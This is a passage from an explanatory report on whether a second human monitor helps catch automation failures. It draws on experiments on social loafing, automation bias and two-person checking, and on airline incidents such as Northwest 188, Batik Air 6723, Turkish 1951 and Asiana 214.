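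Diekmann's 1993 experiment comes close to testing the first kind, although its students differed in how many points they had to give up to act, not in rank. Fixing the problem was worth 100 points to each player. Among students who had to give up 50 points to act, 39 per cent abstained when their partner had to give up the same amount. This rose to 55 per cent when the partner had to give up 40 points, and to 81 per cent when the partner had to give up only 10. In the equilibrium in which both players choose at random whether to act, abstention would fall to 10 per cent in that last case, so this equilibrium is a poor guide to unequal pairs.

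Leaving the task to the better-placed person can work well. Students who would lose 10 points by acting, and whose partner would lose 50, failed to act only 5 per cent of the time. In about 4 per cent of such pairs, neither person would act, compared with 15 per cent of pairs in which both would lose the same amount. With losses of 40 and 50, the figure would be about 18 per cent. A difference between partners seems to help them coordinate only when it is clear. The figures for pairs combine separate groups' answers to a questionnaire, because Diekmann never matched the students with partners.

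In a cockpit, this works only if the senior pilot knows that something needs to be done. A captain who has misread the situation doesn't know that, and may take a first officer's silence for agreement. Deference is therefore most harmful when the captain has made the mistake.

Darley and Latané looked for signs that people leave an emergency to a more qualified bystander, and didn't find any. All five students who believed the other bystander was a premedical student who occasionally worked in emergency wards still reported the seizure, though so small a group is weak evidence. Their explanation was that anybody can report an emergency, while intervening directly often takes skill, knowledge or physical power. By the same reasoning, a junior pilot should find it easier to mention a low speed than to take the controls. But mentioning it may imply that the captain has made a mistake, and nobody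 in the experiment had to correct the person they were reporting to.

### When company makes people more careful

Having somebody else present can also improve performance, which psychologists call social facilitation. Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that the presence of others arouses people, which helps with simple, well-practised tasks. Nickolas Cottrell later argued that people are aroused because they expect the others to judge them. Latané and colleagues redesigned the rope-pulling experiment to account for this effect. In the original, people who weren't pulling stood and watched, so anyone pulling alone had the largest audience and may have pulled harder because of it. That would make the groups appear to loaf. The shouting experiment kept the audience the same, and effort still fell in groups.

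A colleague in a cockpit or car both observes the other person and shares the work. Being observed probably deters visible behaviour, such as picking up a phone or closing one's eyes, but it should do less to prevent daydreaming. The effect may also differ between two pilots. The pilot flying knows that the other pilot's job is to check the flight path, but nobody is assigned to check the monitoring.

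People may also work harder to make up for a partner they expect to do badly. Williams and Karau (1991) reported this in *Social Loafing and Social Compensation* for tasks that people found meaningful. Cheng's model implies the same, since extra effort is more useful when a colleague would miss more. An instructor beside a trainee may therefore watch more closely than either of two experienced captains who think highly of each other. But people can compensate only for a weakness they know about, so they have no reason to watch harder when a trusted colleague has quietly stopped watching.

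If one crew member quietly corrects every slip a colleague makes, the colleague may never learn of them. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, a study of two-pilot Apache helicopter crews, takes up Sagan's earlier observation that a backup makes individual failures less visible. Bakx nevertheless found that the crews made extensive use of their overlapping abilities, which is some evidence that trained pairs don't simply leave things to each other. This evidence comes mostly from interviews and observation, with no comparison of how the same pilots performed alone.

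### Telling diffusion from a common cause

Diffusion happens only when people believe somebody else is on duty and rely on them. They can do this even when the other person doesn't exist, as they did with the recorded bystanders. A common cause, such as fatigue or a misleading display, would affect each person just as much if they worked alone. In the earlier notation, diffusion raises each person's miss rate, q, above p, the rate for someone working alone, while a common cause raises c, the chance that the second person misses what the first has missed.

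After an accident, it is easy to confuse people checking less carefully because others are also checking with people making the same mistake because they rely on the same information. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and Norman suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many of them. He may be right, but 100 diligent reviewers would also have missed it if they had all checked the switches against the same wrong drawing. Similarly, Bakx notes that Apache pilots have had similar training and often belong to the same unit, which helps them anticipate each other but makes it harder for either to bring a fresh view.

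Three invented cases show what to look for.

Suppose two test operators fall asleep in an automated car at four in the morning, near the end of a long shift, and the car hits a parked lorry. Fatigue is the obvious common cause, and records of their sleep and working hours could support it. The operator in the passenger seat may also have been relying on the driver, if she closed her eyes only after checking that he was awake. If people who work the same shift alone fall asleep just as often as those in pairs, fatigue is enough to explain what happened. If they do so much less often, having a partner probably contributed.

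Two pilots are descending with a faulty sensor that makes both altitude displays read 1,000 feet too high. Each pilot checks a display against the altitude they have been told to hold and is satisfied. Neither has relied on the other, and looking harder at the displays would not have helped. Eye-tracking could confirm that both looked, and pilots working alone would probably accept the same false reading. If eye-tracking instead showed that one pilot never looked and just agreed with the other, the false reading would have misled only the pilot who looked, and the other would have missed the error by relying on their colleague.

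The last case is a robotaxi with a safety monitor on board and a supervisor in a remote centre. Both are rested and have a clear view. The monitor reads her messages because she assumes the supervisor is watching, and the supervisor turns to another car because this one has a monitor on board. The taxi runs a red light. This is diffusion of responsibility, since the monitor would probably have looked up if she had believed the video link was down. The company could test this in a simulator by telling half of its monitors that the link had failed, changing nothing else, and comparing how many problems each half missed.

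Researchers can measure the two effects separately. To measure diffusion, they can vary only whether people believe they have a partner, as in the shouting experiment. To measure common causes, they can give the same failures to people who work alone and don't know of each other. Suppose two such people each miss 10 per cent of failures. By chance, they would both miss the same failure 1 per cent of the time. If they do so 3 per cent of the time, something about the failures or the conditions must account for the difference, because neither person had a partner to rely on.

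Such tests can underestimate diffusion of responsibility if people know they are being tested. Bunn warned that the artificial conditions of security exercises are likely to minimise shirking among guards. Comparisons from ordinary work can overestimate it. Bunn also noted that a site may put more guards on duty by making its existing guards work longer hours, which tires them. If a company lengthened its operators' hours to staff pairs, the pairs might miss more than lone operators because they were tired, and the result would look like social loafing.

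## Do pairs catch more automation failures than individuals in experiments?

Few experiments have tested pairs and individuals on the same automation with the same failures. In most of the experiments that come close, pairs did no better than individuals, or not clearly better. But most of these experiments were small, and some gave the second person little chance to help. Pairs clearly did better when two people inspected the same items one after the other, and when people supervising automation expected feedback on their individual performance.

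### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an early experiment comparing individuals with pairs. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. They completed four simulated flights on a desktop computer. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended the response.

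The aid failed 12 times. Six times it didn't announce an event, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. The other six times it gave a wrong recommendation, such as responding to a gauge that was not in the red zone, so a student who followed it would make a commission error. Skitka told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right. They could therefore catch every failure by looking at the rest of the screen.

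Averaged across pairs and individuals, the students made 1.85 of the six possible omission errors and 3.25 of the six possible commission errors. Skitka found no significant effect of a second person on either kind of error and gave no separate averages for pairs and individuals. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), makes the stronger claim that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make both errors, which the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish.

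The result does count against the simplest estimate of what a second monitor adds, which assumes that the two people are equally careful and miss events independently. An average of 1.85 misses out of six events is a miss rate of 31 per cent. If people working alone missed about that many, a pair would miss about 10 per cent, or 0.6 of the six. Given how much the scores varied, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected so large a difference. But if a second person had prevented only a quarter of the omission errors, the experiment would have had only about a one in four chance of showing a significant effect.

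Loafing could explain why the pairs did so much worse than the simple estimate. Two people watching independently would both miss 31 per cent of events if each missed about 56 per cent. Loafing could raise individual miss rates that much, since Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

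But the co-pilots also had a hard job. Skitka's team asked them to watch for every event while solving 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so to catch a gauge in the red, a co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic at the right time and tell the pilot, who had to respond before the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The pairs may have missed as many events as individuals because the co-pilots rarely looked, because they spoke too late, or because the pilots relied on them. Cymek and colleagues point out that Skitka's team did not measure how much each person monitored, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

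More surprisingly, pairs followed the aid's wrong recommendations (commission errors) about as often as individuals did, even though a co-pilot can see the pilot make these errors. Training reduced commission errors more than having a partner did. Students who were first taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them made 2.59 commission errors on average, against 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions. Only telling students that they must verify the aid's advice made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of its messages. None of these measures reduced omission errors, in which the aid gives no message for students to question.

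NASA's Ames Research Center ran a companion experiment with professional pilots, which Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 2001. The pilots still made automation errors with a colleague beside them. But according to Skitka's report, the experiment used only two-person crews, so it can't by itself show whether crews make fewer of these errors than lone pilots. Later papers, including Cymek and colleagues', nevertheless cite it as finding no clear advantage for teams. Any such comparison needs data on lone pilots from another experiment, where the tasks and failures may have differed.

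### Operators of a chemical plant in Berlin

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin recorded how often each person checked the automation, which Skitka had not measured. Their participants supervised an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. In experiments by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013), people who believed that a crewmate was checking the same automation checked it less often and had a higher risk of omission errors than people who believed they were alone.

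These experiments showed that people loaf when they share the job of supervising a machine. Neither compared a pair's combined checks with those of one person, so they don't show whether a pair does better. Cymek and colleagues explain that people working alone already performed close to the maximum, which left a pair almost no room to improve on them.

In 2016, Cymek and colleagues compared pairs with individuals. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, worked for about 48 minutes on three tasks at once. They did subtractions to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change a coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the next chamber replaced the current one.

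Participants in pairs met their partner beforehand, then sat at neighbouring workstations separated by a partition and were told not to talk. Each was solely responsible for their own chemicals and coolant tasks but shared the monitoring with their partner, and they knew that only the pair's joint result would count. Their computers only appeared to be connected, so each person worked separately, and the researchers later counted a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it. With 144 diagnoses, the averages were as follows.

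| Who checked | Diagnoses fully checked | Share of 144 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| The pair together | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two independent people, each as careful as one alone (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

Each member of a pair made significantly fewer checks than a person working alone (about a quarter fewer), but the drop was too small to make a pair worse than one person. People working alone left 22 per cent of the diagnoses unchecked. If pair members checked independently, each could have left up to 47 per cent unchecked before the pair lost its advantage, and they left 41 per cent. Going by the averages, loafing cancelled about half of the benefit a second careful person would have added.

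Cymek and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically, that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person, because the pair's advantage over one person was not significant (p = 0.18). If pairs were really no better, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 18 per cent of the time. But the experiment was so small that its results are compatible with a pair making anywhere from about 6 fewer checks than one person to about 31 more. Two people working at full solo effort would have made 25 more, which is within that range. The averages are uncertain, but they are a better guide here than the significance test.

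The researchers may also have counted each pair's score twice, once for each member. They report 34 degrees of freedom for the comparison between pairs and individuals. This figure equals the number of scores minus the number of groups, which implies 36 scores across the two groups. But 18 individuals and 9 pairs supply only 27 scores, which would give 25 degrees of freedom. If the researchers did count pairs twice, their analysis treated the experiment as larger than it was, and the true range of uncertainty is wider still.

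During the first two of 12 blocks, pairs checked noticeably more diagnoses than individuals. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as they gained practice, while members of pairs checked slightly less, and the pairs' advantage almost disappeared in every later block except the ninth. The experiment doesn't show whether the decline would continue beyond 48 minutes, and a flight or a test drive can last many times longer.

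The study also did not measure whether anyone catches a failure, because the automation never failed. The researchers intended this, to match the reliability of real automation. The number of checks is a good measure of effort but only a rough measure of protection, since one person can click on both readings without thinking about them and another can spot a problem from just one.

### What changes when people expect feedback

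*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by Dietlind Cymek of the Berlin group, filled this gap with two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants monitored it either alone or with a partner. Cymek told some of those with partners that only the team's performance would count, and told the rest that they would get feedback on their own performance afterwards.

People working in pairs who expected no individual feedback checked less and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the failures both partners found, these pairs did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

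A pair can find more failures than one person even if each partner finds 25 per cent fewer than they would alone. If someone alone finds 80 per cent of failures, two partners with independent chances of missing a failure would find 60 per cent each and 84 per cent together. The pair loses its advantage only when someone alone finds about 89 per cent or more. So either the people in these experiments were already finding most failures alone, or the partners tended to miss the same ones, or the pairs had a modest advantage that the experiments were too small to detect.

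The contrast between the two kinds of pair is the most useful result in the Berlin work. People in both kinds had a partner, the same task and the same failures, so the difference in their checking must come mostly from what they expected to happen afterwards. This fits Karau and Williams's claim that people loaf when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution. It also suggests that supervisors working in pairs don't inevitably loaf.

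Expecting feedback was enough to improve monitoring, since the feedback came only after the experiment and couldn't have taught anyone to monitor better during it. The effect might not last into the hundredth week of a job, particularly if the feedback was nearly always "no failures occurred".

### Checking one after the other

In all these experiments, both people were on duty at the same time. The Berlin group then studied people who check one after the other, which Cymek calls sequential redundancy. In two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, participants inspected the quality of chemical products, again alongside other tasks. Cymek recounts the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024).

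Neither person reduced their effort when the second couldn't see the first's verdicts. But the second person checked much less and missed more defects when they could see the first person's verdicts and those verdicts were nearly always right. They did not put the saved effort into the tasks that only they did. The first person, whose verdicts a colleague would see, kept checking as carefully as somebody working alone. Teams in both experiments still checked more products and found more defects than individuals did.

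Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E among similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. Participants had to move the mouse over an image to sharpen it piece by piece, which let Cymek record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. A coloured frame put them under time pressure, and individuals found fewer than half of the Es.

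In the first of these experiments, inspectors couldn't see their partner's results. In the second, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to be the first inspector's but came from a script. The script marked every target correctly for three quarters of the session and then marked none, as if a dependable colleague had suddenly become distracted. The second column below covers only that last quarter.

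| Who inspected | Targets found, partner's results hidden | Targets found, after the marks stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First member of a pair | 50% | 44% |
| Second member of a pair | 46% | 34% |
| The pair together | 71% | 67% |
| Two people working alone, if independent (calculated) | 64% | 59% |

Pairs did much better than individuals in both cases, and the difference was highly significant. They did somewhat better than two people would working independently, each with the effort they make alone. This was because several paired inspectors found more than the lone ones, though the differences between individuals could be due to chance. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about three to four over the 320 images, compared with fewer than two for a person alone.

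These results show how well two people can do when neither reduces their effort. They don't show much about how partners affect each other's mistakes, because Cymek combined the records of two strangers whose computers were not connected. In the second experiment, the person in second position never saw the marks made by the person whose record was combined with theirs. A second inspector who saw a real first inspector's marks, with many missing, might have searched harder or been misled.

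In that experiment, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors (about 7 seconds versus 9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). The gap between first and second inspectors may therefore be due as much to extra care by the first, who knew a colleague would see their work, as to loafing by the second.

How much the second person checks seems to depend on how much the first has missed. Cymek describes a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document for errors after somebody else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the reviewer was less reliable. In an experiment on ultrasonic images of a copper component, some inspectors were told that a highly experienced colleague had already inspected the images, and others only that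 another person had. The earlier inspector had found only 66 per cent of the flaws, and both groups did equally well. Apparently the visible misses mattered more than the colleague's reputation. The Berlin experiment of 2007 also found that people can check more when their partner performs badly.

Good automation may go months without a failure, so neither member of a crew gets much chance to see the other miss one.

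It isn't clear why sharing the work made people loaf in 2016 and 2018 but not when they checked in turn without seeing each other's results. Cymek suggests that competing tasks encourage loafing, which fits the 2024 experiments, where there were none. But participants in 2022 did have competing tasks, and those who couldn't see their partner's verdicts still didn't loaf. The remaining explanations are that partners in 2016 and 2018 worked at the same time, or that the results differed by chance, since the experiments were small. If working at the same time is the cause, pairs in cars and cockpits may loaf too, because both people usually have to watch at once.

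### How much the missing advantages prove

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched six databases for quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare. They found nine: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing, and four psychological studies of proofreading and visual search. None found two people better than one at detecting errors. The reviewers rated most of the studies as fair quality and called for more research.

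Nine studies that found no advantage for pairs are more informative than one. If pairs were better and each study had a one-in-three chance of detecting the advantage, all nine would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time.

That calculation needs nine separate, fair tests of what pairs catch together, and the review probably has fewer. The two aviation studies are presumably Skitka's and Mosier's, and Mosier's had no pilots working alone. The three chemical studies are presumably from the Berlin group, which used much the same simulated plant each time and measured individuals rather than pairs in its 2007 and 2013 experiments. The pairs in 2018 who expected individual feedback and the teams in 2022 did better than people working alone, which is also hard to reconcile with the review's uniform result. Cymek's 2024 experiments came too late to be included in the review.

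A larger problem is that these experiments use too few pairs. Each pair takes two people but yields one score, so a study comparing pairs with individuals needs 50 per cent more participants than one comparing two groups of individuals. The 2016 experiment had 36 participants. Judging by the spread of its results, researchers would need about 225 (75 pairs and 75 individuals) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage as large as the one it observed. An advantage of that size would matter in practice, because it would cut the share of unchecked diagnoses from 22 per cent to 13 per cent.

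The experiments give good reason to reject the squared miss rate as a forecast of how well pairs supervise automation together, but not to conclude that a second person adds nothing. The pairs in Berlin most plausibly gained about half of what they would have gained without loafing, though this estimate rests largely on one small experiment.

### When the partner is a machine

A person who supervises automation alone may in effect be working in a pair. The machine also monitors for problems, and the person may leave part of the job to it, much as they would to a colleague.

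*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked. The robot only mimicked inspection, and its marks were scripted. They were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and then left out five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

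Both groups spent the same time on the boards, uncovered about the same area and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that those with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If so, measures of visible effort, such as clicks or even eye movements, could underestimate how much attention people lose when they share a task. This could equally be called automation complacency. The students had just seen the robot mark 72 defects without a mistake, and they may have trusted it for that reason, without feeling any less responsible.

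Skitka's NASA report also describes a separate experiment that found a larger effect of the same kind. All 80 students worked alone, half with the automated aid and half with only the gauges and map. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

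Adding a human monitor may therefore create a group of three, counting the machine. A supervisor who already leaves most of the watching to the machine has less effort left to withdraw when a colleague arrives, so the colleague may do less harm than the comparison with a lone worker suggests. But the colleague will probably rely on the same machine, and then both people are likely to miss whatever it misses. Researchers could test these effects by varying the presence of both the aid and the colleague in the same experiment, but none of these experiments did so.

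### From students to crews

Most participants in these experiments were students who learned an unfamiliar task and did it for about an hour. Some of the differences between them and professional crews probably bias the results against pairs. Pilots have assigned roles and expect the kind of individual assessment that made such a difference in the 2018 study. They can also talk to each other, whereas participants in Berlin worked in silence on either side of a partition.

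Other differences probably make the experiments' results too optimistic. Students know that researchers are watching them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers who ran the robot experiment say that people lose more motivation in longer shifts with routine tasks and little monitoring or feedback. Much of a night flight or a day of testing a car that rarely errs is like that. Their experiment didn't measure this, and Cymek says that tests in real workplaces with skilled workers are needed to find out how serious the problem is.

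Failures were also far more common in the laboratory than in real operation. Skitka's aid made 12 mistakes in four short flights, and one in ten of Cymek's images contained a target. When problems are that common, a person who stops checking soon has a chance to learn that they should have continued. The 2016 experiment had no failures, which is closer to ordinary operation, and its paired participants did gradually check less.

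The effect of expertise is harder to judge. Professional pilots know how an aircraft should behave, so they may notice problems that a student would overlook. But this would help lone pilots as well as crews, so both could catch more failures without the difference between them changing. If expert pilots working alone catch nearly every failure, as lone participants did in the earliest Berlin experiments, a colleague can add less.

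Perhaps the largest gap in the evidence concerns mistakes that partners share. In Berlin, little besides the difficulty of the task could make two people fail together. A partition kept partners from distracting, reassuring or misleading each other, and every reading they could check was accurate. In the 2016 study, members of pairs each checked 59 per cent of the diagnoses. If their choices had been independent, they would have checked 83 per cent between them. They checked 87 per cent, so there is no sign that they tended to skip the same ones.

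Two pilots who share a cockpit, a sleepless night and a set of instruments can't count on their lapses being independent. Suppose the members of the 2016 pairs had loafed exactly as much as they did, but with what Swain and Guttmann's handbook calls moderate dependence between them. Together they would have left about 20 per cent of the diagnoses unchecked, against 22 per cent for one person working alone, so nearly all the benefit of the second person would have disappeared.

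## How have whole airline crews lost track of an automated flight?

Accident investigators have studied the shared conditions that the experiments mostly left out. On four flights with two or three qualified pilots in the cockpit, for a time none of them noticed that the aircraft had passed its destination, left its route or lost too much speed. Two of the flights landed safely and two crashed just short of the runway.

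The fact that both pilots failed isn't enough alone to show that either was relying on the other. That conclusion needs more evidence, such as a pilot's statement that he assumed his colleague was checking.

### Northwest 188: two pilots and two laptops

On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet with 144 passengers on board. Its pilots had been out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributes the loss of contact to an incomplete change of radio frequency.

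Just before 18:57, a controller in Denver told the crew to change frequency, and the first officer read the new one back correctly. On this aircraft, a pilot dials in a frequency and then presses a button to make it active. The first officer probably started dialling and never finished, while the captain, who was the pilot flying, was probably in the lavatory. A flight attendant was in the cockpit in his place, as security rules required, and dinner had just arrived. The NTSB noted that, with the captain away, there was no second pilot who might have noticed that nobody had called the next controller.

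After dinner, the pilots discussed a confusing new system for requesting their monthly schedules that came with Northwest's merger with Delta. The captain took out his laptop to show the schedule he had hoped to avoid. A few minutes later, the first officer took out his own laptop and began teaching him the system. The captain later thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes, which is a fifth of the time they were out of contact.

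The pilots had plenty of chances to notice. Between 19:32 and 20:11, the airline's dispatchers sent eight text messages. When the NTSB recreated the flight in a simulator, each message triggered a green alert that flashed for 30 seconds on a screen both pilots could see, then stayed lit. The aircraft also displayed at least nine messages about its position as it neared Minneapolis. At about 20:01, it reached the end of its programmed route, and the mode shown on both pilots' main displays changed from navigation to heading. None of these alerts made a sound. The pilots had taken off their headsets and heard chatter from the cockpit speakers, but they didn't recall hearing their own call sign.

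Shortly before 20:13, a flight attendant called the cockpit to ask when they would land. The captain looked down and saw no flight plan on the computer. His map showed Duluth on one side and Eau Claire, a Wisconsin city beyond Minneapolis, on the other. The first officer called air traffic control at once, and only then noticed the message alert. A routine call from someone outside their conversation got the pilots' attention when eight silent messages had not, presumably because the interphone rings and needs an answer.

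The NTSB blamed distraction. One conversation occupied both pilots, so their lapses had a common cause. Neither pilot told investigators that he had been counting on the other to watch. They may have done so without realising it, but distraction is enough to explain the lapse. A lone pilot could also have opened a laptop, but this distraction involved one pilot teaching the other. In this case, the second pilot seems to have made the first less attentive.

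There is better evidence that the controllers relied on one another. One got no answer from the aircraft and thought the previous controller had already switched it to the next frequency. A manager in Denver saw that the aircraft's electronic record had passed to Minneapolis and assumed radio contact was back. The manager on duty in Minneapolis believed somebody had already alerted the national network that handles such events, but nobody had. Under FAA rules, controllers were to treat an aircraft as possibly suspicious after five minutes without contact, but almost half an hour passed before anyone realised that this one was out of contact.

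This resembles diffusion of responsibility, although the controllers had other reasons for assuming all was well. They had no standard way to record whether a pilot had checked in. They also told the NTSB that airliners fell out of contact as often as several times a shift, usually briefly.

### Batik Air 6723: one pilot resting, then two asleep

On 25 January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air A320 fell asleep on the way from Kendari to Jakarta with 153 passengers aboard. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and the pilots' accounts of the days before.

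Both pilots had started work short of sleep, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2025). The captain had slept for two hours that evening. The first officer had slept for about five, but he kept waking to help with his month-old twins, and he had spent two days moving house. He told the captain before departure that he hadn't had enough rest. Both had exceeded the airline's requirement of nine hours off duty, with 35 and 53 hours. A company nurse checked their blood pressure, heart rate and alcohol levels, and passed them as fit.

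The two pilots flew to Kendari overnight, and the first officer slept in his seat for about half an hour while the captain did both pilots' jobs. On the way back, the first officer was the pilot flying. At 07:37 Jakarta time, they reached cruising altitude, took off their headsets and turned up the speaker. The captain asked if he could sleep, and the first officer agreed and took over the captain's monitoring as well. At 08:22, the captain woke and offered to swap. The first officer declined, and the captain went back to sleep.

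At 08:43, the first officer read back an instruction from Jakarta's controllers and, moments later, fell asleep himself. He had been steering around bad weather, so the autopilot was holding a fixed heading instead of following the route. Thirteen minutes later, a controller asked how much longer the aircraft needed that heading. Nobody answered. Controllers called another 14 times and asked other aircraft to try. At 09:11, the captain woke, saw that they were off course, and woke the first officer. *A320, en-route, southeast of Karimunjawa Indonesia, 2024*, a summary of the incident, reports that the aircraft flew more than 200 nautical miles out of contact.

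Some airlines allow "controlled rest", in which one pilot sleeps briefly in the cockpit while the other watches. AeroXplorer's *Batik Air Pilots Fell Asleep Mid-Flight, Indonesian Authorities Reveal* describes controlled rest as a way to manage fatigue and applies the term to the first officer's sleep on the flight out to Kendari. KNKT, however, concluded that the airline's pilots probably treated sleeping in flight as a normal way to make up for too little sleep beforehand, and it called this practice improper.

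Controlled rest can make sense if the resting pilot wakes more alert for the landing, but the other pilot has to stay awake. In this case, the other pilot had already said he was short of rest.

The captain did rely on the first officer, but he openly handed over the whole job with the first officer's agreement. The first officer knew that nobody else was watching, so diffusion of responsibility can't explain why he fell asleep. Fatigue can, because both men had slept too little and worked through the night. According to KNKT, night duty shifts the body's sleepiest time to around eight in the morning, less than an hour before the first officer nodded off.

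To guard against this, the airline required cabin crew to check the cockpit every 30 minutes, but its manual didn't specify how or by whom. At 08:29, the first officer called the cabin to ask whether turbulence was bothering the passengers, and the flight attendant counted this call as a check. The next check would have been due at 08:59. The first officer had probably been asleep for about 15 minutes by then, and the captain didn't wake for another 12 minutes.

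KNKT doesn't say what woke the captain. The speaker was loud enough for a pilot to hear the controllers, so their calls may have helped. But the crew had not answered them for a quarter of an hour, so the recovery was partly due to luck.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a third pilot to watch the other two

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, had a third pilot to help monitor the flight. The first officer was at the controls and still gaining experience of airline flying, while the captain both monitored and instructed him. Because instructing added to the captain's workload, the airline put a "safety pilot" in a seat behind them, who was supposed to warn the crew of anything important they missed.

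The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left one, which wrongly showed minus 8 feet. Once the crew had set the flaps for landing and begun to descend, the autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot was using the correct height from the right altimeter, so it kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path, and the aircraft slowed down.

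The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) gives the following sequence.

| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| About 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | The engines go to idle, and "RETARD" appears on both pilots' displays |
| 10:24:36 | Above 1,300 ft | The safety pilot says that a radio altimeter has failed, and the captain agrees |
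| 10:25:17 | Below 800 ft | The captain starts the landing checklist |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | The speed falls below the selected 144 knots |
| Shortly before 10:25:47 | Just under 500 ft | The safety pilot tells the cabin crew to sit down, as the captain has asked |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | The control columns shake to warn of a stall, and the safety pilot warns of low speed |
| 10:25:56 | Below 420 ft | A pilot selects full power |
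| 10:26:02 | Ground | The flight recorder stops |

In a stall, the wings no longer produce enough lift to keep the aircraft flying. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

The safety pilot had noticed the faulty altimeter and said so more than a minute before the stall warning, but nobody in the cockpit connected the fault with the engines. The Dutch Safety Board found that neither the pilots' manuals nor their training explained the connection, so a third pilot with the same training was unlikely to make it. In a study for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) calls the crash an "automation surprise" and discusses how training can leave pilots with faulty ideas of how their automation works.

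The problem was also hard to notice during the approach because the controllers had brought the aircraft onto its final course above the normal descent path. It had to lose both height and speed, so for a while the pilots would have expected the engines to be idling.

Once the aircraft was on the descent path and its speed fell below 144 knots, the pilots no longer needed special knowledge of altimeters to see that something was wrong. They could tell from the speed display and the raised nose. They spent the next 24 seconds, until the stall warning, on a landing checklist that they should have finished by 1,000 feet. Because visibility was poor, the airline's rules required them to break off the landing if they hadn't finished it by then.

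The safety pilot's main job was to catch what the others missed, but at the critical moment he was sharing their workload. He had just passed on a message that the cabin was ready, and then the captain asked him to warn the cabin crew. The Board concluded that the safety-pilot system "did not work sufficiently well" on this flight.

The Board thought that a prompt and correct response to the stall warning would have kept the aircraft flying. The first officer began the right response at once, pushing the power levers a little more than halfway forward. Then the captain took control, and the Board assumed that this interrupted the first officer. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full power.

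The captain may have watched the speed less closely because he had a safety pilot behind him, but nothing in the record shows it. The heavy workload and the crew's shared ignorance of the fault explain more.

### Asiana 214: a warning heard and discounted

Asiana flight 214 also had three pilots in the cockpit when it approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013, but one of them spoke up before the situation became desperate. A captain who was new to the Boeing 777 was flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the monitoring pilot was both his instructor and the commander of the flight, and a first officer was observing from the seat behind.

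The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. Pilots mentioned the outage nearly two hours before the landing, according to the cockpit recording summarised by Gregor (2013) in *Group Chairman’s Factual Report of Investigation*.

According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on the approach, so the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting another autopilot mode. But the autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so the plane started to climb instead. He switched the autopilot off and pulled the power back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

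The autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. The crew turned each one off, but the two were never off together, according to an NTSB presentation on the accident.

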